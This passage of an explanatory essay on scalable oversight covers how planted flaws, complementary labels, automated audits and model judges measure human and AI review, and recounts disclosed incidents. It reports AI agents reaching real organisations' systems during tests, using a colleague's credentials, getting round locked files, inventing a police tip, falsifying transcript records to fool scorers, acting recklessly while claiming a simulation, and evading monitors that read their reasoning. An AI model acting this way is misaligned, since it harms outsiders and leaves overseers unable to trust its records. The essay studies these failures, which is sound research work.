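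The hit rate (the share of flawed answers that judges flag) means little without the false-alarm rate (the share of originals they flag). The table shows a hypothetical trial with 100 originals and 100 flawed copies.

| Judges | Flawed copies flagged | Originals flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 40 | 10 | 65% |
| With assistant A | 70 | 40 | 65% |
| With assistant B | 70 | 10 | 80% |

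With assistant A, judges catch 30 more flaws but also reject 30 more originals, so the assistant has only made them more suspicious. With assistant B, they also catch 30 more flaws but reject no more originals. Some rejected originals may have flaws of their own, so it helps to ask judges what the flaw is.

Half of the answers in this trial are flawed, which is unlikely in real use. If only ten of 1,000 answers are flawed, judges with assistant B will catch seven of them and reject 99 good answers, so about one in 15 rejected answers will be flawed.

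### An early trial with summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran an early version of this trial at OpenAI. Labellers received a passage, such as a short story or a news article, with a summary of one aspect of it, and listed as many faults in the summary as they could find. Some summaries came from a model, some from people trying to write a good one, and some from people asked to include a flaw that was hard to detect. Half of the labellers also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

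Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's criticisms and 27% without them. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

A labeller who sees eight criticisms might accept bad ones. To check this, the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge whether each criticism of those summaries was valid. They considered 71% valid when labellers had assistance and 73% when they didn't. Assisted labellers reported more valid faults per summary, 0.96 compared with 0.62. The assistance therefore seems to have worked like assistant B in the invented trial.

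Labellers found fault with 54% of ordinary model-written summaries when working alone and 78% with assistance, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The planted flaws were useful because these figures alone don't show whether labellers became more accurate or just harsher.

Even with assistance, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Anyone who read the whole passage carefully could probably have found most of the flaws, so the trial tested whether assistance made up for inattention more than whether it made up for a lack of expertise. The 2022 models also wrote weak criticisms, which labellers rated as much less helpful than those written by people.

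Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could detect flawed answers with how well it could describe the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities shrank in larger models. A model may therefore have information about a flaw that it leaves out of the criticisms people rely on.

### Spotting the edit instead of the flaw

An audience member at the 2023 talk objected that judges might learn to detect any alteration, whether or not it made the answer worse. Leike agreed this was a good point and said that flawed answers should come from a natural distribution, meaning roughly that they should resemble mistakes a model would make by itself. He expected that other giveaways could be difficult to remove, and was unsure how much they would matter in practice. He also said that if an AI plants the flaws, an AI assistant may have a good sense of what they look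 like, and the trial would then measure the wrong skill. He repeated the warning in 2024, when he called planted flaws "tampers".

One way to check for this is to add a third version of each answer, in which someone has reworded a passage without making it wrong. Suppose judges flag 60% of the flawed copies, 50% of the harmlessly edited ones and 10% of the originals. They seem to detect flaws very well if we compare only the flawed copies with the originals, but the harmlessly edited copies show that most of their success comes from noticing edits.

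Planted flaws can also be too easy to find. When a listener asked whether the flaws planted in 2022 were less subtle than the model's own, Leike replied that people may have introduced flaws that weren't hard to find. OpenAI's critic models, which had trained on planted bugs, later missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did. But Leike reported in 2024 that when people used a critic to judge model-written programs without running them, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. That trial was small and noisy, so the critic may still have been useful on natural bugs.

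Developers can also train a model to plant flaws that are as subtle and as serious as possible. Leike calls this an adversarial evaluation. It can reveal weaknesses in the judge that people planting flaws by hand would not have tested, and it gives a better idea of how the judge would do against a model trying to deceive it.

Someone still has to confirm that each alteration makes the answer worse. If nobody can, the researchers no longer have a known answer. If researchers keep only the flaws that people miss, the trial will also understate how well people do alone and so exaggerate the value of assistance.

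### Ruling out a wrong answer

A person has to be able to recognise a flaw to plant one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a method that requires less of each expert. A cardiologist who can't identify a patient's illness may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. A judgement that only rules out one option is called a complementary label. With enough of these labels, researchers can estimate how often a model is right without knowing the right answer to any question.

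Suppose each question has K options and the model chooses the right one with probability A. A specialist rules out one option, drawn evenly from the K − 1 wrong ones. When the model is right, it can't have chosen the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1 ÷ (K − 1). So

rate at which the model picks the ruled-out option = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1)

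which rearranges to

A = 1 − (K − 1) × (rate at which the model picks the ruled-out option)

With four options and a rate of 10%, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. This holds even if the model strongly prefers some wrong options to others, as long as each wrong option is equally likely to be drawn.

To make each wrong option equally likely to be ruled out, Yin and colleagues assign a different specialist to each of the K options. For each question, they pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. A "no" rules the option out, which gives a complementary label. A "yes" gives the full answer, which is an ordinary label. The researchers can combine both kinds of label.

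Each complementary label contains less information than an ordinary one, so a developer needs more of them. For the same precision, the number needed is

1 + (K − 2) ÷ A

times as large. A model that is right on 70% of four-option questions requires about 3.9 times as many labels. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, the figure is 71.

Yin and colleagues used datasets with known answers and generated the ruled-out options from the answer keys, without involving specialists. This tests the mathematics but not whether real experts can provide such labels. On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimated accuracy of 92.7% for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the same as the full answer key gave. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the estimates averaged 77% over three runs, close to the true 78%, but had a standard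 deviation of about 12 points.

The method did worst on the task of sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. It estimated an accuracy of 11%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, while ordinary labels gave an estimate of 19%. Combining the two kinds of label usually gave steadier estimates than using either alone.

Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide software that designs AI agents by trying many designs and keeping those that score well. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on all three datasets tested. It is hard to tell how much the labels contributed, because the hand-designed agents had not gone through a similar search, and the researchers reported whichever of two scoring methods worked better.

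The formula can be badly wrong if the draw isn't even. Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly and picks a tempting wrong option on the rest. If specialists rule out only the other two wrong options, the model never picks a ruled-out option, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100%. If they always rule out the tempting one, the model picks it 30% of the time, and the estimate is 10%.

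Specialists' mistakes can also distort the estimate. With an even draw and no such mistakes, the same model would get the correct estimate of 70%. If 5% of the options that specialists rule out are actually correct, and these mistakes are unrelated to the model's own, the estimate falls to about 61%. Yin and colleagues also mention specialists who are unsure, fields that overlap and open-ended questions that nobody can turn into a list of options.

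The method needs at least three options. It can't help directly with Leike's yes-or-no question about whether an agent harmed someone, because a specialist who can rule out "no" has already answered it. The method fits better where knowledge is divided among many people. When a large online service breaks down, for example, each engineer may be able to rule out their own component, even if nobody yet knows where the fault is.

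### Auditing one model with another

Developers can also use automated auditing, in which one model, the auditor, invents a whole situation and plays every part except that of the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the user's messages and makes up the results when the target tries to read a file or send an email. A model judge then labels the trajectory.

In a simulated version of the clinic, everything that happens is in the transcript, so the judge doesn't have to look for patients missing from it. The researcher also knows what opportunity to misbehave the auditor was supposed to create.

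Anthropic released Petri, a tool for this, in October 2025. Researchers describe a situation in ordinary language and the auditor acts it out. The judge scores the transcripts for problems such as deception, and people can read the most worrying ones. In a first test of 14 models in 111 situations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Some models reported their employers for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that these models were following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm.

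Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) extended the test to 181 situations. Two models took turns as auditor and three judged the results, giving each target 1,086 scores. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when the simulated user asked.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike called automated auditing the best measure of alignment his team had, though "very imperfect". Anthropic has used Petri, an automated auditing tool, on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would see the results as neutral.

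A model's average score depends heavily on which situations the researchers choose. For *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had an auditor continue 100 real coding sessions from partway through, leading each towards a situation where the tested model might exceed its instructions. They tested three models in three situations, in 900 audits overall.

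In one situation, the target could not upload its work with its own login details, but a colleague's were in a nearby file. Targets used the colleague's details in one to six of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. Across all situations and models, the rate of overstepping ranged from 1% to 94%, and the situation made more difference than the model. The models still differed in some situations. When a target needed to change a locked file, all three models sometimes got round the lock. After the researchers added an explicit rule against this, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped entirely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, continued.

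### Checking the judge's labels

An audit depends on the accuracy of the judge's labels, so researchers have compared some of them with people's. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score them too. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying these two models' mistakes, so other models might have done better with instructions written for them.

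They also planted flaws in whole models. They gave a model hidden instructions to behave oddly in some way, then ran the same evaluation on that model and on an ordinary copy. The scores clearly separated the two for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. A quirk that a model has instructions to display may be easier to detect than one that develops by accident in training.

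Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, checked labels for a single behaviour, whether the target voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts. Claude Opus 5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with these ratings when it judged this behaviour alone, and 0.76 when it scored about forty behaviours at once. For GPT-5.4, an older model, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.16.

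Two features of this check make the agreement less reassuring. The researcher didn't know which model had written each verdict, but read the judges' verdicts and reasons before giving a rating and may have been swayed by them. The sample also included only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, so the check can't reveal cases that all the judges missed, which are the cases overseers have most reason to fear.

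Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had validated their judges' scores for misbehaviour in general. Two leading judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes gave very different scores. Both rated one set of transcripts for how far Claude Opus 4.8 had put users' wishes ahead of the developer's instructions, for example by skipping an approval step. Claude Opus 5 never gave more than 4 out of 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17 scores of 5 or more.

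### When the target suspects a test

A model that recognises an audit may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers can count how often the audited model says it suspects a test, but it may suspect one without saying so. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat this count as a lower limit. They get something closer to an upper limit by showing the model a transcript of an audit and one of real use, then asking which is more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

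Most audits fall well short of that. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* that models chose the audit as the real deployment only 4.6% of the time. When they gave the auditor material from real deployments, such as instructions, tools and code, the figure rose to 32.8%. How often the target models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, though the models could still usually identify the audits.

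Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the target criticise each of the auditor's moves before the real target saw it. The audit's share of comparisons won rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for the more capable Opus 4.8. Lim and Neo's audits, which began with real sessions, came much closer to passing as real. A model judge preferred them to other real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the sessions they started from and 29% for invented audits. Lim and Neo used a separate judge instead of asking the target, so their percentages aren't comparable with Ahlqvist's.

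Making an audit more realistic can change what it tests. When Anthropic made the temptations in Petri less obvious, some target models took fewer drastic actions, apparently because they never noticed the opportunity. A lower score therefore doesn't mean that a model would resist a temptation it noticed.

Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a similar case in which GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a simulated power station. In the original audit, it found that the company was sending false figures to the regulator. It alerted the regulator, and did so again after a director told it to stand down. In the more realistic version, the station had not exceeded any legal limit and nobody told GPT-5.5 to stand down. It raised a single alert through the approved channel. Its lower score on realistic audits like this one is partly due to the test being easier. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, scored worse on realistic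 audits because it more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work.

In January 2026 Leike thought that awareness of testing explained little of the recent improvement in Anthropic's models. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that the company had found and removed training data that made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, and that the final model was much less suspicious of tests and much less misaligned. If the model's good behaviour had depended on that suspicion, we would expect its behaviour to have got worse. But other changes to the training could have hidden such an effect, and Leike said he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

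### Errors that nobody thought of

Results on planted flaws carry over to natural ones only if the two are about equally easy to find. Suppose reviewers check a program with 100 planted bugs and find 70 of them, along with 35 natural bugs. If natural bugs are just as easy to find, the reviewers have also found 70% of those, so the program started with about 50 and 15 remain. If natural bugs are half as easy to find, the program started with about 100 and 65 remain. The reviewers' results would be the same in both cases, so the trial can't show which is true.

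Complementary labels similarly depend on whoever wrote the options. If the right diagnosis isn't on a list of four, every specialist will correctly rule out their own option. A model that picks from the list will be wrong every time, but the formula will give it an accuracy of 25%.

In an audit, someone has to describe the misbehaviour before a model can look for it. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the research group Transluce's work, Schwettmann (2025) said this is harder than it sounds, because people disagree even about what counts as sycophancy. Transluce trains models to search for situations that trigger a given behaviour. These searches can uncover rare and serious failures, but they don't show how likely the situations are to arise in real use.

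In the clinic example, a researcher could plant trajectories in which the agent fills the emergency slots without permission, and measure how often reviewers notice. But if the researcher doesn't think to test for that error, reviewers could catch every planted error and still miss that one in real use.

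## Records of agents at work, and who noticed the harm

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test records for anything similar. Between July and October it published several cases in which Claude had affected outsiders during a test. Nobody had planted these errors, so they give some idea of who notices when an agent's work harms outsiders.

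| Case and month of disclosure | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | What an outcome signal would have shown | Who labelled the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to three organisations' systems (July) | from April | 24 July | Whether the model finished its exercise | AI agents that searched the records, and Anthropic's staff |
| A fourth incident of the same kind (September) | January | August | A run that used up its computing budget | Anthropic, while collecting files for an outside investigator |
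| A false tip to the police (October) | 18 July | 28 September | A form that went through, then a spam mark | Anthropic |

### Six runs out of 141,006

The tests in the July disclosure were hacking exercises in which the model had to find a piece of secret text on an invented company's machines. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

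Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had detected anything.

The exercises did have an outcome check, based on whether the model found the flag. A run would count as a success even if the model found the flag by breaking into the wrong company. If the model took a stranger's data and then ran out of time, the run would count as a failure, the same as one that achieved nothing.

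One outside party, a public software library, automatically removed a harmful package that one of the models had published there, but 15 outside systems had already run it. The library's software had labelled the package correctly, yet the removal evidently didn't lead anyone back to the trajectory that produced it. Anthropic learned of the incident from its own review.

Reading a sample would probably not have helped. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a team that read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. It would have had to read roughly 55,000 to have a 95% chance. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before July the company monitored some of its riskiest evaluations, in some cases live, and for the rest generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

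### The case that the search missed

Anthropic had used AI agents for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The agents overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had agreed to investigate. The overlooked transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

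That run would have been hard to spot from its result. SecurityWeek reports that it ended only when the model ran out of computing budget. In 87% of its recorded reasoning, the model treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and in 1% it considered that they might belong to someone else.

Anthropic described this case on 9 September, along with a much larger search of roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

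People could not have done this work. At one minute per transcript,

481 million minutes ≈ 8 million hours ≈ 4,000 working years

if a working year has 2,000 hours. Just the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take one person 77 years. A minute is also far too short for many of them. The runs behind the four incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of work by the model, and one contained 1,881 actions.

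The finding that there were no other serious cases therefore rests on a model's labels. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of all serious incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed this search also already knew what those four incidents looked like.

### The same transcripts, a different verdict

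In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were in a simulation, they usually wrote in their reasoning that they still believed it, and they attacked real systems as a result. By September the company had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements.

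The change did not come from learning that more people had been affected. It came from experiments on the transcripts, most of them on the run by Claude Mythos 5, the one that had published the harmful package:

- Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run by itself. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly said so at only 1% of its actions.
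- It restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model now said that its target might be real about 88% of the time, up from 11%. It went on acting outside the test environment about as often as before.
- It added a line stating outright that the system was live. The model then always gave up its original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.
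- It interrupted the run to ask whether the model's actions might be doing real harm. The model admitted this 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on. Anthropic did not find evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Models graded most of the answers in these experiments, and Anthropic could not check all the grades by hand, so it trusts differences between conditions, such as 13% versus 27%, more than any single percentage.

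Whether a trajectory harmed someone and whether the model misbehaved therefore need separate labels. The answer on harm was yes in both reports, but the answer on misbehaviour changed within six weeks, even though the transcript was the same and its readers worked for the company that had built the model.

A model judge made much the same mistake as in the July reading. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because after reading Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor concluded that the environment was simulated and nobody was being hurt. Recchia's freelancers had a similar problem when they read GPT-4's answer before doing their own research. Anthropic also tested a different set of monitors, which watch a run as it happens and block dangerous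 actions, and these caught the behaviours reliably. They can judge an action to be out of bounds without having to work out what the model believed.

### A tip that the police never saw

Anthropic's October disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), lists four kinds of less dramatic behaviour, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't contain a description.

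Claude had instructions not to create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but they didn't mention forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

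Until then the police had known nothing about it. They looked through the website's records and found the tip marked as spam, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Nobody had forwarded it to an investigator.

If the test had scored Claude on task completion, the tip would have counted as a success, because the website accepted the form. The spam label was right for the police's purposes and kept a made-up witness out of a murder case, but it also meant that no person looked at the tip and wondered who had sent it. A tip that got past the filter would have done more harm, but it might not have been any easier to trace, because Claude had left the name and contact fields empty. A detective who followed it up and found nothing would have had little reason to suspect an AI.

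Anthropic and the police department agree on most of the facts but describe the harm differently. Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Nobody acted on the tip, so a labeller judging by consequences would rate the case close to "harmless", but one judging by the model's actions would not, because the model invented evidence in a murder inquiry.

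The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In this case the outside tester did the labelling, and it published its own report on 4 August. Anyone who read ten of the 43 runs at random would have had a better than 90% chance of seeing at least one of the nine, so finding misbehaviour this common doesn't require searching millions of transcripts.

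### Investigators who had to rely on a model

The attack on Hugging Face left about 1,300 transcripts, a small record by Anthropic's standards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six days that two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent at OpenAI trying to understand the attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face says that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, so in this case the target did respond. The attack was easier to notice than one agent reading a database because it involved hundreds of agents and lasted for days.

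Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years. If the three investigators worked ten-hour days, they had about eight minutes for each transcript.

The investigators therefore had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free, or roughly $300 per transcript. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

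METR also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious software change with an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the episode, its assessment was even further from METR's view. It suggested that the first copy may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved the change.

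GPT-5.6 Sol also had a possible conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of it. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they could not rule it out and weren't confident they would have noticed.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, the agent had at some point made the record show a different command from the one it ran. A labeller who reads a falsified transcript perfectly will still give it the wrong label. All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool an automatic scorer, not a person. But METR's search missed some tampering that the investigators already knew about, and successful tampering would be harder to find.

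Some of the answers also depended on definitions. METR had a model count the agents that showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the count came to at least 20%. Earlier counts with looser criteria gave around 50%.

### Labelling harm on purpose

Researchers also build collections of trajectories to label for harm. Most use simulated situations, as automated audits do, so the record contains everything relevant.

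*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, ToolEmu. A language model stands in for the agent's tools, making up plausible results when the agent tries to send money or delete a file. The researchers wrote 144 test cases, each listing ways the agent might cause harm, and a second model judged the record of each run. People who checked the failures identified this way considered 68.8% of them realistic. According to the model judge, even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases.

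The researchers compared the model judge with human labellers using Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, allows for agreement by chance. By this measure, the judge agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.48 on safety in both cases. If half of the trajectories were unsafe, that would mean two people disagreed on 26% of them, even though nothing was hidden from them.

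R-Judge, by Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), tests how well models can judge whether an agent acted safely. It has 569 records of agents at work, which people labelled as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, had an F1 score of 0.74, and no other model did much better than chance. If half of the records are unsafe, a model that flags every record scores 0.67, so 0.74 is not impressive. On an earlier version with 162 records, people scored about 89% and GPT-4 about 72%.

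Model judges soon improved. AgentAuditor, by Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), gives the judge a memory of labelled examples with explanations, and the judge looks up the most similar ones before deciding about a new record. A Gemini model using this method reached about 96% on R-Judge. The same researchers built a collection of 2,293 records with both strict and lenient labels for ambiguous cases. For example, if an agent asked to free up disk space deletes some old photographs without checking, a strict labeller might call that unsafe and a lenient one might not. Recording both labels avoids having to treat either as wrong.

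OS-Harm, by Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues (2025), tests agents on 150 tasks in which they control a realistic computer desktop. In some tasks the user has bad intentions, in some an attacker has hidden instructions for the agent, and in others the agent may cause harm by its own mistake. The model judge's safety verdicts had an F1 score of 0.79 against human labels, well below AgentAuditor's result on R-Judge. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and judges differ, but a high score on short written records doesn't guarantee a high score on longer, messier work.

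As with planted flaws, even a score of 96% would mean less on real records, where harm is much rarer. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful trajectories and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test set with 500 of each, it flags 475 harmful trajectories and 25 harmless ones, so 95% of its flags are right. On Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would catch five or six of the six bad ones and also flag about 7,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to check more than 1,200 flags for each real incident. At ten minutes per flag, the full review would take nearly 1,200 hours, which a company could manage, but on 481 million transcripts the same judge would produce about 24 million false alarms.

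The labels in these collections also record judgements about hypothetical harm, such as whether an invented bank transfer would have hurt someone if it had been real. Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident with simulated tools. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

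### Conversations with people in distress

Chatbots can harm people through conversation alone. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped improve how ChatGPT responds to users who may be suicidal, psychotic or too emotionally dependent on it. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from different models and judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the topic.

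The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of these answers, leaving roughly a quarter in dispute on a subject where a bad answer could contribute to a death. If they had given yes-or-no verdicts and made independent mistakes, this level of agreement would correspond to individual accuracy of roughly 82% to 87%. They agreed more than TASTE's researchers did on research proposals, as we might expect, since their profession has guidelines and they see what happens to their patients.

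OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was around 1.2 million people. If clinicians spent five minutes reviewing one conversation from each person, they would need 100,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 2,500 clinicians. OpenAI instead had clinicians help define good and bad answers and used automatic tests for most of the measuring.

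Nobody in this process observes whether a user came to harm. Following up with users would be intrusive, and deliberately giving some of them answers that clinicians consider dangerous would be indefensible. The clinicians' labels are therefore the best available. But conversations with machines are fairly new, and if the whole profession is wrong about what helps people in them, nobody could tell from the labels.

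### Too much to read, or too hard to understand?

Evan Hubinger, Leike's colleague at Anthropic, thinks the main problem with current trajectories is that there are too many, and they are too long, for people to read them all. A person who read one could still understand it. On this view, human labelling in 2026 was limited more by people's time than by their ability.

METR's experience supports him. The investigators believed that a reasonable human researcher, given the same instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the mistakes their AI analysts made. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look. Finding the right transcripts was the slow part in all these cases, and once people had them, nobody seems to have doubted that a real organisation had been affected or that the police tip was false.

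If he is right, better filters and larger budgets should help a lot, as Shlegeris also argues. A first stage that passes on 2% of transcripts cuts 4,000 years of reading to 77. A filter ten times as selective would cut it to less than eight years, which a small team could manage, provided that the filter doesn't discard the serious cases.

But people sometimes gave the wrong label even when a filter had picked out the case. Anthropic uses automatic monitors to find faults in its training environments, such as tasks that a model can cheat on or can't solve honestly. In its August post, the company said that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. It didn't say whether the reviewers were rushed or didn't understand the warnings. By the spring, faults were appearing faster than people could deal with them.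 In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments.

Reading one trajectory at a time may also not be enough. An agent in the Hugging Face incident might send a few messages, run an experiment that another agent had asked for and stop. To judge its part in the attack, METR had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them and forward to the agents that read them. With 1,200 agents, there are about 720,000 pairs that could have influenced each other, so the work can grow much faster than the number of transcripts. This is still a problem of volume in Hubinger's sense, because a person could understand the link between any one pair.

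His view fits least well when the label concerns a model's reasons. Anthropic's staff had the Mythos 5 transcript, several weeks and tools for examining the model's internal activity. The tools gave only weak evidence that what the model wrote differed from its internal state. When the researchers asked the model how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. The exchange takes a minute to follow, but reading it more slowly won't reveal which figure, if either, the model believed.
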